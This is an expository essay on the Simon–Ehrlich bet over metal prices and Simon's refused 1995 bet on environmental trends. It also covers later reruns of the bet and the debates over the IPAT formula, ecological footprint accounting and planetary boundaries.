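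Simon expected prices to jump from time to time. He thought people's efforts to get around the shortage, including recycling, would then bring the price below its old level, according to Human Progress' *Luck or insight*. Ehrlich expected prices to climb because a growing population would use up resources faster than anyone could replace them.

Simon's views had attracted much less notice than Ehrlich's, which is apparently why he proposed a bet, according to WUTC (2014), a public radio station. In *Social Science Quarterly*, he asked how often a prophet has to be wrong before people stop believing in him, according to the Independent Institute. He offered to bet $10,000 that the cost of raw materials, "including grain and oil", would not rise in the long run, according to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025). His opponents could choose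 the materials and any period longer than a year.

### The terms and the cheque

Ehrlich, the ecologist John Harte and the physicist John Holdren accepted the bet. They chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a ten-year period starting in September 1980. On paper, they bought $200 worth of each metal. In September 1990 the two sides would value the same quantities again and adjust for inflation with the US consumer price index. If the metals had gained value, Simon would pay the difference, and if they had lost value, Ehrlich's group would pay it.

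*Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski, 2022) points out that investors would call Simon's side of the bet a short sale. He carried the larger risk because his possible loss had no limit, while Ehrlich's group could lose no more than the original $1,000, adjusted for inflation, even if the metals became worthless. According to Human Progress, Simon cut the stake from $10,000 to $1,000, saying that the principle mattered more than the money, and Ehrlich and his partners complained. The contract cancelled the bet if the United States was at war on 24 September 1990. Iraq had invaded Kuwait that August, but American forces did not start fighting until January 1991.

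Consumer prices rose by 58 percent over the decade, so the basket had to be worth about $1,580 in 1990 just to keep up. It was worth about $1,004. Ehrlich's group owed the difference, and Simon received a cheque for $576.07, dated 11 October 1990. The real fall was therefore

576 / 1,580 ≈ 36 percent.

Ehrlich's cheque was 58 percent of the original $1,000, but that comparison mixes 1990 dollars with 1980 dollars. Copper rose from about $1.01 a pound in 1980 to $1.23 in 1990, more slowly than most other prices, so several accounts are wrong to say that all five metals became cheaper even before adjusting for inflation.

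| Metal | Real change, September 1980 to September 1990 | Real change between yearly averages |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | −19% | About −20% |
| Chromium | −40% | Slightly down |
| Nickel | −4% | Slightly down |
| Tin | −72% | Down more than 60% |
| Tungsten | −57% | Down more than 60% |

Accounts of the bet usually quote the September figures. These imply a loss slightly larger than the cheque, so at least one of them must be slightly inaccurate. The yearly averages come from Our World in Data.

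Tin and tungsten account for about two-thirds of the loss. Until 1985, purchases of surplus metal under an international agreement had propped up the price of tin, which collapsed when the money ran out. The price of tungsten fell as China exported large amounts cheaply. Substitutes also contributed, as Simon had expected. Meadows (1991) mentions hard ceramics replacing tungsten steel, aluminium and plastic replacing tin in food packaging, and optical fibre replacing copper wire.

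### How the losers explained it

Ehrlich sent Simon the cheque with a sheet of metal prices and no note, according to Weeks (2014), in *The Bet*. Donella Meadows, lead author of *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study that warned of resource depletion, quoted Ehrlich in her newspaper column of 28 March 1991. He said that the bet "doesn't mean anything" and compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says how well things are going as he passes the tenth floor. He still expected the metals to become more expensive eventually, but called this a minor point compared with the planet's shrinking capacity to absorb human impacts.

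In *Betrayal of Science and Reason* (1996), the Ehrlichs argued that metals were a poor proxy for environmental harm. They wrote that Paul and his partners had known this in 1980, and that soil, forests, groundwater and species mattered far more. That order of priority is reasonable, but Ehrlich had not always treated minerals as a side issue. The bet was a fair test of his 1974 forecast, quoted in Bauch's *The Bomb That Never Went Off*, that before 1985 accessible supplies of "many key minerals will be nearing depletion".

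Meadows reported a different complaint about the choice of measure, that prices barely reflect physical scarcity until a resource is nearly gone. On this view, Ehrlich should have bet on the grade of ore that miners dig, or on the capital it takes to produce a ton of metal. But ore grades and prices can fall together, as the investor Jeremy Grantham explained in a letter to clients, *Time to Wake Up* (2011). He supposed that poorer ores raised costs by 2 percent a year while better methods cut them by 3.2 percent, so prices fell by 1.2 percent. A bet on ore grades would have tested only the first of these effects, whereas Simon and Ehrlich disagreed about which was larger.

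The Ehrlichs also said in 1996 that Simon had goaded the scientists into the bet by accusing them of being unwilling to back their predictions with money. In a passage quoted in Bet On It's *Is Ehrlich the Least Hansonian Thinker Ever*, they called bets "a poor way to settle disputes about the human future". Simon did goad them, but Ehrlich does not sound reluctant. When he accepted, he wrote that he wanted to take up the offer "before other greedy people jump in", and he complained that the stake was too small.

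Their 1996 book blamed the fall in prices on the early-1980s recession, which reduced demand for metals, and on the 1979 oil price rise, which helped cause the recession. Meadows had reported a related argument in 1991, that expensive oil had pushed metal prices to a peak just as the bet began and cheap oil later pulled them down. The history supports both accounts. In Steamthing (2006), a literary critic reworked the bet with US Geological Survey prices and found that tin was at a record high in 1980 and that chromium had reached one shortly before. Sabin (2013), in *Betting the Future of the Planet*, a chapter of his history *The Bet*, agrees that Simon might not have won if the bet had started on another date. Still, the oil shock had already happened when Ehrlich signed, and he was betting that high prices would rise further.

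In private, Ehrlich eventually conceded more. A friend of thirty years recalls in Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026) that Ehrlich admitted he had not known enough economics to appreciate how strongly markets push commodity prices down. If so, he came to think he had lost because Simon's mechanism worked, not only because the timing was unlucky. The friend argues that Ehrlich was still right about the larger issue, because a stable climate and clean air, like Punjab's groundwater, have no market price that rises as they run short. This argument is strong and explains why Ehrlich later offered to bet on environmental trends instead, but it doesn't apply to metals, which have owners and prices.

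Meadows also described a bet that the other side lost. Hugh Ellsaesser, a global warming sceptic, had bet the climate scientist James Hansen $100 that none of the years from 1990 to 1992 would be the warmest on record. Ellsaesser lost within six months and said of Hansen, "I think he lucked out."

### Was Simon lucky?

Other researchers have tested the luck explanation by rerunning the bet from different starting years. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill*, tried every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008. Pooley and Tupy, writing for Human Progress, compared the prices with workers' hourly pay, as did Cox and Alm, whose essay the Mackinac Center describes. Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, extended the price data to 2024. In the table, "real" means adjusted for consumer prices, as in the original bet. None of these researchers scored the bet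 in nominal prices.

| Rerun | Price measure | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamthing | Real | 1955–1980 | Ehrlich wins, basket up 56% |
| Steamthing | Real | 1980–2005 | Simon wins, basket down 47% |
| Kiel and colleagues | Real | Every ten years, 1900–2008 | Ehrlich wins 61.6% |
| Kiel and colleagues | Real | Every 25 years, 1900–2008 | Ehrlich wins 59.5% |
| Our World in Data | Real, each metal separately | Each decade since 1900 | About even |
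| Human Progress | Hours of work | Every ten years, 1900–2019 | Simon wins 54.2% |
| Mackinac Center | Real | 1980 to 2007, or to 2011 | Ehrlich wins |
| Mackinac Center | Hours of work | 1980 to any year up to 2015 | Simon wins |
| Kirchner | Real | 1980–2024 (tungsten to 2019) | Only copper and chromium up |

Kiel and colleagues conclude that Simon was lucky, and 1980–1990 was one of the 15 worst periods for Ehrlich's side in their data. But their 99 periods overlap heavily and contain only about ten separate decades, and winning six decades out of ten is not much different from chance.

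The form of the bet also favours the buyer of the metals. A $200 holding gains $200 if its price doubles but loses only $100 if the price halves. If each of the five metals were equally likely to double or halve, the buyer would profit whenever at least two doubled, which would happen 26 times in 32. So Ehrlich's side could win most of these bets even if metals had no tendency to become more expensive. This probably explains much of the gap between the results of Kiel and colleagues, who score the whole basket, and those of Our World in Data, which scores each metal separately.

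Over more than a century, real prices of the five metals rose and fell but ended near where they started. Yet the world now produces about 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900, and 250 times as much nickel. Ehrlich's theory gave no reason to expect flat prices when demand grew that much. Simon was lucky to win in that decade, but he was closer than Ehrlich to the truth about scarcity.

Reruns of the bet that price the metals in hours of work are weaker evidence for Simon. The dollar price of the basket rose about thirtyfold between 1900 and 2019, roughly in line with consumer prices, while blue-collar pay rose about 236-fold. Workers can therefore buy far more metal, but also far more of most other things. Pooley and Tupy raise Simon's winning share to 69.9 percent by leaving out years when the United States was at war. They include the War on Terror in those years, so the exclusion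 probably removes much of the commodity boom of the 2000s, when Ehrlich's side would have done well.

That boom convinced Grantham that the pessimists had finally been proved right. In April 2011 he reported that real prices of 33 commodities had fallen by more than 70 percent in the century to 2002 and had then made up the entire loss. In July he argued in *Resource Limitations 2* (Grantham, 2011) that Simon would have lost on four of the five metals if the bet had run from 1980 to 2011. The economist Mark Perry drew the opposite conclusion from long-run real prices, writing in a reply that Simon was "more right than lucky" (quoted in People and Resources, *Julian Simon got lucky (or not)*, 2010).

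Grantham later changed his mind. *A mea culpa for not recognizing the 2011 resource bubble* (2015) quotes him admitting that Chinese demand had fooled him and that dwindling resources had not caused the surge in prices. Another pessimist, the banker Matthew Simmons, lost a $5,000 bet during the boom. He wagered in 2005 that oil would average more than $200 a barrel in 2010, but Sabin reports that it averaged $80.

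The price decline Perry reports is also open to question. NBER's *Real Commodity Prices over the Long Run* (2013) reports that the economist David Jacks found an overall rise in real commodity prices since 1950. Kirchner, using Jacks's updated data, calls the rise modest and finds that an index of 42 commodities was still lower in 2024 than in 1980.

Emmett and Grabowski find that, with the information available in 1980, Ehrlich should have won more often than not if he had chosen his portfolio carefully. He therefore lost partly because of his choice of metals, which Simon had left to him, and partly because of bad luck.

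### From metal prices to famine

The record since 1900 gives a rough idea of how much the result should have changed anyone's mind. Kiel and colleagues found that a buyer in Ehrlich's position would have lost about 38 percent of ten-year bets over a century in which the metals did not run out. Someone who thought the metals were close to running out should have put the chance of losing much lower, perhaps at 10 percent. Simon's win was therefore almost four times as likely if the metals were not running out, and a person who began at even odds should have become about 80 percent sure that they were not. The bet is hardly evidence against the milder claim that metals will become more expensive over several centuries.

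Metal prices are a poor measure of famine, but Simon's offer had also included grain. A bet on wheat would have been a much closer test of the forecast that farmers could not keep up with population. Ehrlich's group would still have lost, since American export wheat cost about $173 a tonne in 1980 and $136 in 1990, a fall of about half after inflation.

Low wheat prices would have been evidence against the claim that the world could not grow enough food, but they would not have shown that everyone could get food. The Ethiopian famine of 1983–85, midway through the bet, killed several hundred thousand people while the world price of grain was falling.

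## The 1995 offer to bet on environmental trends

Ehrlich later called the metals bet trivial and said he and his partners could have bet on the atmosphere or the loss of species. Simon quoted the remark in an essay that Bradley (2021) reprints as *The Special Case of Paul Ehrlich*. By then, Ehrlich had already tried to make that kind of bet.

On 12 May 1995, Simon published an article in the *San Francisco Chronicle* called "Earth's Doomsayers Are Wrong". As Schneider quotes it, Simon claimed that "Every measure of material and environmental welfare" in the United States and the world had improved. He dared environmentalists to bet that "any trend pertaining to material human welfare" would get worse, according to The Scientist's *Notebook*. Simon repeated the offer in *Resources and Population* in 1996. He would stake a week's or a month's pay, let the other side pick the trend, the country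 and the year, and give any winnings to research.

Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider, both at Stanford, answered in the *Chronicle* within days. They offered to bet $1,000 on each of 15 trends, predicting that every one would worsen over ten years. They later said they had picked so many to keep a statistical fluke from deciding the result. They would compare 1994 with 2004 for most trends, but use three-year averages for temperature, rice and wheat.

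| Group | What Ehrlich and Schneider bet would happen |
|---|---|
| Climate and air | Higher average temperature; more carbon dioxide; more nitrous oxide; more ozone in the lower atmosphere; more sulphur dioxide emitted in Asia |
| Land and food per person | Less fertile cropland; less agricultural soil; less rice and wheat; less firewood in developing countries |
| Forests, fisheries and species | Less virgin tropical moist forest; a smaller ocean fish catch per person; fewer plant and animal species |
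| Disease and inequality | More deaths from AIDS; lower sperm counts and more reproductive disorders; a wider wealth gap between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity |

Scientists chosen by the president of the US National Academy of Sciences would judge the result in 2005, according to A Medley of Potpourri's *Julian Simon* (2018). Simon might have objected to these judges, since his 1996 article criticised a 1993 summit, organised by the Academy, that declared humanity was nearing a crisis over population and the environment.

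### Why Simon refused

Simon turned the bet down within the week. He told the *Chronicle* that he did not bet on "particular physical conditions such as the ozone layer". The list included ground-level ozone, which damages lungs and crops, but not the ozone layer. *The Simon-Ehrlich bet* (Collins, 2011) quotes a fuller explanation that Simon gave in a 1997 magazine interview. He compared himself to someone who predicts that athletes will do better at the next Olympics, and said that Ehrlich and Schneider wanted to bet on the condition of the track or the weather instead.

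He wanted direct measures of welfare and named several he would accept: life expectancy, illness and death rates, calories per person, food prices, fish consumption including farmed fish, and deaths from skin cancer. Bet On It's *Truth Serum* quotes this list and two other reasons he refused. One was that his theory concerned what people achieve in free markets, and governments can worsen environmental problems by meddling in markets or failing to protect property. The other was that pollution often rises while a poor country industrialises and falls once its people are richer, a pattern economists call the environmental Kuznets curve. Economics Detective (2016) adds that he thought the trends too hard to quantify.

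Simon's refusal was mostly consistent with his offer to bet on human welfare, but not with the boast that came with it, which also covered "environmental welfare". The boast was false when he made it, because carbon dioxide was rising and tropical forest was shrinking, and in the 1996 article he changed "every measure" to "almost every measure". The Olympic comparison also does not apply to everything on the list. AIDS deaths are a direct measure of welfare, and Simon had said he would accept bets on death rates, so he could have taken that bet and declined the one on nitrous oxide.

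In a passage from their 1996 book, quoted by Econlib (2008), the Ehrlichs wrote that Paul and Schneider had hoped to make Simon retract his claim, to win $10,000 to $15,000 for environmental charities, or to show the public that he "won't back up his own rhetoric when seriously challenged". They said they had achieved the last. They would not let him switch to measures such as life expectancy, arguing that he had said all trends were positive and that people need to fix the bad trends whatever else is improving. Their remark that bets are a poor way to settle disputes comes from the same passage, just after they used Simon's refusal to bet as evidence against him.

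Simon made the same complaint about Ehrlich, who would not repeat the metals bet. Ehrlich had called it "an excellent bet" on BBC television and said he happened to lose. Simon agreed that a good bet can lose, but said that anyone who thought this one was excellent should be eager to make it again.

Simon and Ehrlich might both have accepted a bet on food prices. Food prices were on Simon's list, and Ehrlich had said he had no doubt that food would become scarce enough in the next century to be expensive even in the United States. But Ehrlich had not given a date for this, which a ten-year bet would need.

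### Who would have won

In *Care to Wager Again?*, Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021) worked out what would have happened if Simon had accepted. Where the list used a term that scientists do not measure, they used the closest available data and marked the result as problematic. For "fertile cropland" they reasoned instead that, because the world's population grew by about 14 percent in the decade, there must have been less good land per person, even if farmers drained some wetlands and ploughed some pasture. They then extended each series to the latest data they could find.

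| Period | Ehrlich and Schneider win | Simon wins | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–2004 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 1994 to latest data | 9 | 3 | 3 |

At $1,000 a trend, Simon would have owed $10,000 in 2005, about seventeen times the cheque he had received in 1990.

Any panel would have struggled to judge some of the trends. Biologists do not know how many species exist, even to the nearest million, so they cannot compare the totals for two years, although extinctions have almost certainly outnumbered new species. The bet on sperm counts also covered reproductive disorders, with no rule for deciding the winner if one got worse and the other got better. Researchers still disagree about whether sperm counts are falling worldwide.

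Simon does better over the longer period partly because some of the damage peaked. By UN estimates, AIDS deaths peaked at about 2 million a year in 2004, the year the bet would have ended, and have since fallen by about 70 percent as more patients received effective drugs. China's sulphur dioxide emissions rose until about 2006 and then fell steeply, as the Kuznets curve would suggest, but they fell because the government made power stations clean their smoke. Similarly, Sabin points out that Simon liked to say American air was getting cleaner but did not acknowledge that warnings from environmentalists like Ehrlich had helped bring about the laws that cleaned it.

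Desrochers and colleagues also scored the measures that Simon had preferred. A baby born in 1994 could expect to live 66.1 years, and that figure had climbed to 68.7 a decade later and to 72.6 by 2018. The food supply per person also increased. Only skin cancer went against him, as the rate rose slightly after adjusting for an ageing population. Desrochers and colleagues call the long-run results on the original 15 trends "mixed", but conclude that events largely bore out Simon's optimism.

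A nine-to-three loss is worse than "mixed". Simon would also have lost badly at the bet's deadline. Critics who reject Ehrlich's claim that his famines were only late cannot give Simon an extra fifteen years to win. The later data are good evidence of how the world has changed, and on that question Simon's own list of measures supports him much better than the 15 trends do.

### The ocean catch and the fish people ate

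The bet on fisheries shows how Ehrlich and Schneider could be right about an indicator while people became better off. They predicted that the ocean harvest per person would fall. By FAO's figures, fishing crews caught about 85 million tonnes at sea in 1994 and about 86 million in 2004, while the population rose from 5.66 billion to 6.45 billion. The catch per person was therefore

85 / 5.66 ≈ 15.0 kilograms in 1994, and 86 / 6.45 ≈ 13.3 kilograms in 2004.

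That is a fall of about 11 percent, and Ehrlich and Schneider would have collected their $1,000.

Over the same decade, fish farmers roughly doubled their output. Desrochers and colleagues found that consumption of farmed and wild fish combined rose 7 percent per person between 1994 and 2004, and another 17 percent by 2015. Simon expected people to respond to a shortage in this way. When crews could not catch enough wild fish to meet demand, farmers could make money by raising more.

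Even so, crews now overfish more than a third of the stocks that FAO assesses, up from about a tenth in the 1970s. Some farmed fish eat meal made from wild fish, so fish farming still depends partly on the ocean. Bryan Caplan, the economist who writes Bet On It, points out that nobody owns the fish in the open sea, so Simon's own view of property would lead one to expect overfishing there.

Of the trends in the offer, the amount of rice and wheat grown per person was the closest to Ehrlich's original forecast. FAO's figures imply that it fell by about 5 percent between 1992–94 and 2002–04. People still had more calories to eat, because other foods more than made up the difference.

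### How much a win would have proved

A result is evidence for one theory over another only if the two imply different probabilities for it, and for much of the list, Simon's and Ehrlich's theories implied nearly the same ones. Carbon dioxide had risen every year since scientists began continuous measurements in 1958. Simon expected a larger, richer population to burn more fuel, so he had no reason to bet against another rise. If his theory implied a 98 percent chance of a rise and Ehrlich's implied 99 percent, seeing the rise would move someone who started out undecided only from 50 to 50.3 percent in Ehrlich's favour.

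The bet on the wealth gap has a different flaw, which is that the gap can grow even when everyone gets richer. If the richest tenth own $100 for every $1 that the poorest tenth own, and both double their wealth, the gap grows from $99 to $198. In Bet On It's *The Simon-Ehrlich Rematch*, Caplan asks why Ehrlich and Schneider did not bet on the income of the poorest tenth instead. He also notes that wealthy people burn almost no firewood, so less firewood per person could be a sign of progress.

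The 15 bets were also not independent. Cropland per person and soil per person are nearly the same quantity, and both shrink when population grows faster than farmland. The choice of years favored Ehrlich and Schneider, much as the 1980 starting date had favored Simon in his earlier bet with Ehrlich. The world did warm by about a third of a degree Celsius between 1992–94 and 2002–04, but the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 had temporarily cooled the earlier period, which made the increase larger.

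Ehrlich's side can fairly claim that many parts of the environment were deteriorating and that Simon had denied it. To claim more, they would have to show that the deterioration was making people worse off on the whole, but during those ten years people lived longer and ate more. Simon's side can say that welfare kept improving, but this does not make the damage harmless. Collins answers the Olympic comparison by observing that athletes would do even better on a good track, so people can be richer than their parents but still poorer than they might have been. Legal Planet disputes that such trends are remote from human welfare, citing people with lung disease from polluted air.

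### Does betting temper forecasts?

In 1968 Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve, but with $15,000 at stake he offered what Caplan calls "15 mild-mannered claims". Caplan concludes from their wording that even the prospect of a bet makes people think more carefully, and he describes betting as a truth serum that can make notorious doomsayers "temporarily reasonable".

In a 1989 magazine interview, Schneider said that scientists who want public support need media coverage, so they "offer up scary scenarios" and say little about their doubts. He also said he hoped scientists could be both effective and honest, and he objected when critics left that out. In a 1996 article, Simon went further and attributed to him a sentence about "stretching the truth" that he had never said, an error Simon himself reported to the editor. Schneider's account supports Caplan's insofar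 as it describes how forecasters gain attention from dramatic claims, an incentive that a bet counters by rewarding claims that come true.

Still, the list is weak evidence that Ehrlich changed his mind. Simon had said that every measure was improving, so Ehrlich and Schneider only needed to find some that were not, and anyone trying to win would choose the safest ones. Ehrlich apparently did not become more cautious in his other public statements. In a 1994 essay, he and his co-authors wrote that the population of 5.5 billion had "clearly exceeded" what the Earth could sustain, and put the ideal number at 1.5 to 2 billion. Sabin quotes Ehrlich as saying in a 2011 interview that "society as we know it is going to collapse".

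A defender can reply that the mild claims deserved attention because they were mostly right. A warming climate and shrinking forests are serious problems even if they don't lead to mass starvation, and someone who read only Ehrlich's 1995 list would have been well informed about the environment. That is a good defence of the list, but it does little to defend the 1968 forecasts, which were wrong and which the list did not repeat.

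Simon's challenge let his opponents pick any trend in human welfare, so they could have bet on deaths from famine. Ehrlich and Schneider left famine out of their offer. They may have thought famines were too irregular for a ten-year bet, since a single war could decide the outcome. But in 1968 Ehrlich had been willing to predict the effects of famine within a decade.

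## From famine to ecological footprint and planetary boundaries

Ehrlich had begun to measure the population problem by environmental damage long before he offered Simon the 15 trends. *The Population Bomb* has a section on pesticides, pollution and carbon dioxide called "A Dying Planet", but the book opens with famine, which got most of the attention. Over the next forty years, famine became one danger among many, and the Ehrlichs came to judge humanity's prospects mainly by the condition of the planet.

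### The impact formula

Ehrlich and Holdren (1971), in *Impact of Population Growth*, set out to refute the idea that population growth did little to harm the American environment. They wrote a society's total impact on its environment as

I = P × F,

where P is the population and F is the impact per person. F rises as people consume more and can fall if they switch to cleaner technology. Splitting F into affluence (A) and technology (T) gives the better-known version, often called IPAT:

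I = P × A × T.

If A is income per person and T is damage per dollar of income, the formula is true by definition, because the people and the dollars cancel out. This makes it useful for bookkeeping. Since 1971 the world's population and its income per person have each roughly doubled, while carbon dioxide emissions per dollar have fallen by nearly half, so yearly emissions are about 2.4 times what they were (2.15 × 2.1 × 0.53). But for the gases that destroy the ozone layer, factories cut T almost to zero, and emissions collapsed although P and A kept rising. The formula fits both histories, so no one can use it to predict whether the environment will get worse.

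Ehrlich and Holdren also made the testable claim that impact per person (F) tends to rise with population (P). A larger population has to mine poorer ores, pump water from further away and farm worse land, all of which take more energy per person. Damage can also come suddenly. In their example, a lake can break down the sewage of 500 people, but 505 people may overload it. If a population doubles and its total pollution must stay the same, each person has to pollute half as much. They thought this would typically double the cost of pollution control per person and quadruple the total cost.

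Ehrlich and Holdren were arguing partly against the biologist Barry Commoner, who blamed polluting technology far more than population. According to MAHB's *A Brief History of "IPAT"*, published by a group that Ehrlich co-founded, the two were dismayed in 1969 that Commoner was telling people not to worry about population growth or rising consumption. Commoner was closer to right about pollutants that governments chose to regulate. American sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by more than 90 percent since 1970, while the population has grown by about two-thirds. Carbon dioxide fits Ehrlich and Holdren's view better, since cleaner technology has so far only slowed the growth of world emissions.

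The 1971 paper mentions that 10 to 20 million people starve each year, but says little else about famine. It discusses fisheries, carbon dioxide and carrying capacity, and warns that even without further growth, the population "could easily destroy civilization as we know it". Ehrlich published it in the same year as the revised *Population Bomb*, many years before the deadline for the famines he had predicted.

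### From famine to collapse

Holdren and Ehrlich (1974) attacked the belief that environmental damage is mostly local pollution that people can reverse. By 1990 the Ehrlichs were defining overpopulation by resource depletion and environmental degradation. Ehrlich (2010), in *The MAHB, the Culture Gap, and Some Really Inconvenient Truths*, began his list of the parts of "the human predicament" with climate disruption, species loss and toxic chemicals.

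The Ehrlichs' 2009 remark that *The Population Bomb* was "much too optimistic" depends on this change of measure. Judged by famine deaths, the book was far too pessimistic, as the Ehrlichs partly admitted in the same essay. They meant that it had underestimated environmental dangers, because in 1968 they had not known about the threat to the ozone layer or that gases other than carbon dioxide were also warming the planet. Those are good reasons to worry more about the environment, but they do not correct the book's famine forecast.

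Ehrlich and Ehrlich gave the fullest statement of the new position in *Can a Collapse of Global Civilization be Avoided?* (2013), published in a Royal Society journal. They wrote that for the first time "a global collapse appears likely", and named overpopulation, overconsumption by the rich and poor choices of technology as the main causes. These are the three terms of the impact formula. Famine, previously the forecast event, was now one of the causes of the forecast collapse. IPS's *Experts Fear Collapse of Global Civilisation* (2013) quotes a passage in which famines, epidemics and shortages bring about a "gradual breakdown".

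Replying in the same journal, the Cambridge engineer Michael Kelly (2013) objected in *Why a collapse of global civilization will be avoided* that the Ehrlichs had listed dangers without assessing progress against them, and that human ingenuity had overcome earlier predictions of this kind, including Malthus's. Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2013), in *Future collapse*, asked in reply, "have Malthus (or we) really been wrong about food security?" They pointed out that roughly 850 million people were seriously undernourished, while the world's entire population in Malthus's day was only about a billion.

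About 850 million people were hungry in 1968, if the UN's estimate of one person in four is right. By 2013 the world had 3.6 billion more people but roughly the same number of hungry ones, so the share had fallen by half, to 12 percent. The Ehrlichs agreed that existing harvests could nourish everyone if people shared the food equally. They feared that climate change would later make this impossible, which is a serious argument but doesn't answer Kelly's point about the past.

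### How to calculate an ecological footprint

Since the 1990s, people who believe that humanity has exceeded the Earth's carrying capacity have often cited its ecological footprint, a measure that William Rees and Mathis Wackernagel popularised. The footprint is the area of land and water that a population needs to produce what it consumes and to absorb its carbon dioxide. For each product, the calculation is

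footprint = (amount consumed ÷ yield per hectare) × equivalence factor.

The equivalence factor adjusts for the fact that some land is more productive than other land. A hectare of cropland is about 2.5 times as productive as the average productive hectare, so it counts as 2.5 global hectares. Someone who eats 300 kilograms of wheat a year, grown at 3 tonnes per hectare, therefore has a wheat footprint of

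(0.3 ÷ 3) × 2.5 = 0.25 global hectares.

Carbon dioxide takes another step, because nobody grows it. The accountants subtract the share that the oceans absorb, then work out how much forest it would take to absorb the rest. Suppose the same person's car, heating and purchases emit 5 tonnes a year. In the accounts for 2008, the oceans absorbed 28 percent, a hectare of average forest took up about 3.56 tonnes, and the equivalence factor for forest was about 1.26. The carbon footprint is then

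(5 × 0.72 ÷ 3.56) × 1.26 ≈ 1.27 global hectares,

five times the footprint of the wheat.

Footprint accountants test for overshoot by comparing humanity's total footprint with biocapacity, the productive area available, both measured in global hectares. Rees and Wackernagel (2013), in *The Shoe Fits, but the Footprint is Larger than Earth*, give a footprint of 18.2 billion global hectares for 2008 and a biocapacity of 12 billion. Each person therefore used about 2.7 global hectares on average, when only 1.8 were available, which is the source of the claim that humanity uses one and a half Earths. Global Footprint Network (2026), which publishes the estimate, puts the figure for 2026 at 1.73 Earths. Dividing 365 days by 1.73 gives 211, so this year's Earth Overshoot Day is the 211th day of the year, 30 July.

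### The dispute over carbon

Blomqvist, Brook and colleagues (2013), in *Does the Shoe Fit?*, broke the 2008 footprint down by type of land and found that nearly all the overshoot came from carbon dioxide. Without carbon, the world had about 45 percent more biocapacity than it used. Rees and Wackernagel objected that carbon made up only 55 percent of the footprint. Both claims are true, because removing 55 percent of the 18.2 billion hectare footprint leaves about 8.2 billion hectares, well below the 12 billion hectares of biocapacity.

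The carbon footprint depends on the rate at which forests are assumed to absorb carbon. The accounts used 0.97 tonnes of carbon per hectare a year. Blomqvist and colleagues showed that the overshoot disappears at 2.6 tonnes, a rate that many tree plantations exceed. The person in the example would then have a carbon footprint of about 0.48 global hectares instead of 1.27. Many old-growth forests absorb almost no carbon on balance, and using their rate would make the footprint approach infinity. Under the accounts' method, planting eucalyptus over an area less than half the size of the United States would end global overshoot, a policy that Blomqvist and colleagues say no ecologist would recommend.

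Rees and Wackernagel replied that the relevant rate is the one at which the world's forests absorb carbon, which they use, not the rate at which plantations could absorb it. Carbon dioxide is accumulating in the air, so people are emitting more than nature removes. This is a good answer to the charge that the overshoot is imaginary, but it does not justify converting the excess into a number of Earths, because the excess can be measured in tonnes without any assumption about forests. In *The Ecological Footprint Remains a Misleading Metric of Global Sustainability*, Blomqvist and colleagues recommended reporting the tonnes instead.

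Changes in carbon estimates still shift the date of Earth Overshoot Day. It fell six days later in 2026 than in 2025, and Global Footprint Network's *How the Date of Earth Overshoot Day 2026 Was Calculated* (2026) attributes the delay to revised data, mainly a higher estimate of how much carbon the oceans absorb. The revisions moved the date eight days later, while a real worsening of overshoot moved it two days earlier.

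The cropland account matters more to the argument about famine. It compares each year's harvest with what the cropland produced that year, so the two are always roughly equal. Rees and Wackernagel accept this, explaining that people cannot harvest more cropland than exists. They also accept that their accounts leave out soil loss and overfishing, because consistent world data are lacking, and argue that including them would make the overshoot larger. They are probably right, but the omission means the footprint would stay the same if farmers were steadily ruining their soil or emptying their aquifers, which is how the forecasters expected the Green Revolution to fail. A figure of 1.73 Earths is therefore not evidence that food is about to run out.

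### How scientists set a planetary boundary

In 2009 a group led by the Swedish scientist Johan Rockström named nine processes that keep the Earth's environment stable. They proposed a separate limit, called a planetary boundary, for each process they could measure, instead of combining everything into one number. Richardson, Steffen and colleagues were the first to propose limits for all nine, in *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries* (2023).

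To set a boundary, the scientists choose something measurable, such as the carbon dioxide in the air. They compare it with its level in the Holocene, the roughly 10,000 years of fairly stable climate in which people developed farming and cities. They then use climate history and computer models to judge the level at which the risk of large, lasting change begins to increase, and set the boundary there. The Holocene level of carbon dioxide before industry was about 280 parts per million. Richardson and colleagues put the start of increasing risk at 350 and the start of high risk at 450, and chose 350 as the boundary out of caution.

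The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check 2025* gives current values for the nine processes. The table shows one measure for each process, though some have two.

| Process | Measure | Boundary | Value in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Carbon dioxide in the air, parts per million | 350 | 423 |
| Loss of living nature | Plant growth that people take or prevent, as a share of the pre-industrial total | 10% | 30% |
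| Land use | Share of original forest still standing | At least 75% | 59% |
| Fresh water | Share of land with disturbed river flow | 12.9% | 22.6% |
| Nutrients | Nitrogen fixed for farming, million tonnes a year | 62 | 165 |
| Synthetic substances | Share of chemicals released without adequate safety tests | 0% | Above zero |
| Ocean acidification | Saturation of seawater with aragonite, a mineral in shells | At least 2.86 | 2.84 |
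| Haze | Difference in haze between the hemispheres (optical depth) | 0.10 | 0.063 |
| Ozone layer | Ozone, Dobson units | At least 277 | 285.7 |

*Planetary Health Check 2026* (Caesar and Rockström, 2026) again counts seven boundaries as crossed. According to We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026), all seven are further over the limit than at any time on record, while haze and the ozone layer have improved over the past decade. Population Connection, Ehrlich's old campaign group, now also cites the planetary boundaries framework in *Pushing closer to catastrophe*.

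The number of planetary boundaries crossed rose from three in 2009 to four in 2015 and six in 2023, according to the German broadcaster DW. Part of that rise comes from better measurement. In 2025, the Potsdam scientists raised the limit for seawater from 2.75 to 2.86 because they had revised their estimate of preindustrial ocean conditions. A reading of 2.84 falls below the new limit but would have been safe under the old one. The ocean is becoming more acidic, but it did not cross a physical threshold that year.

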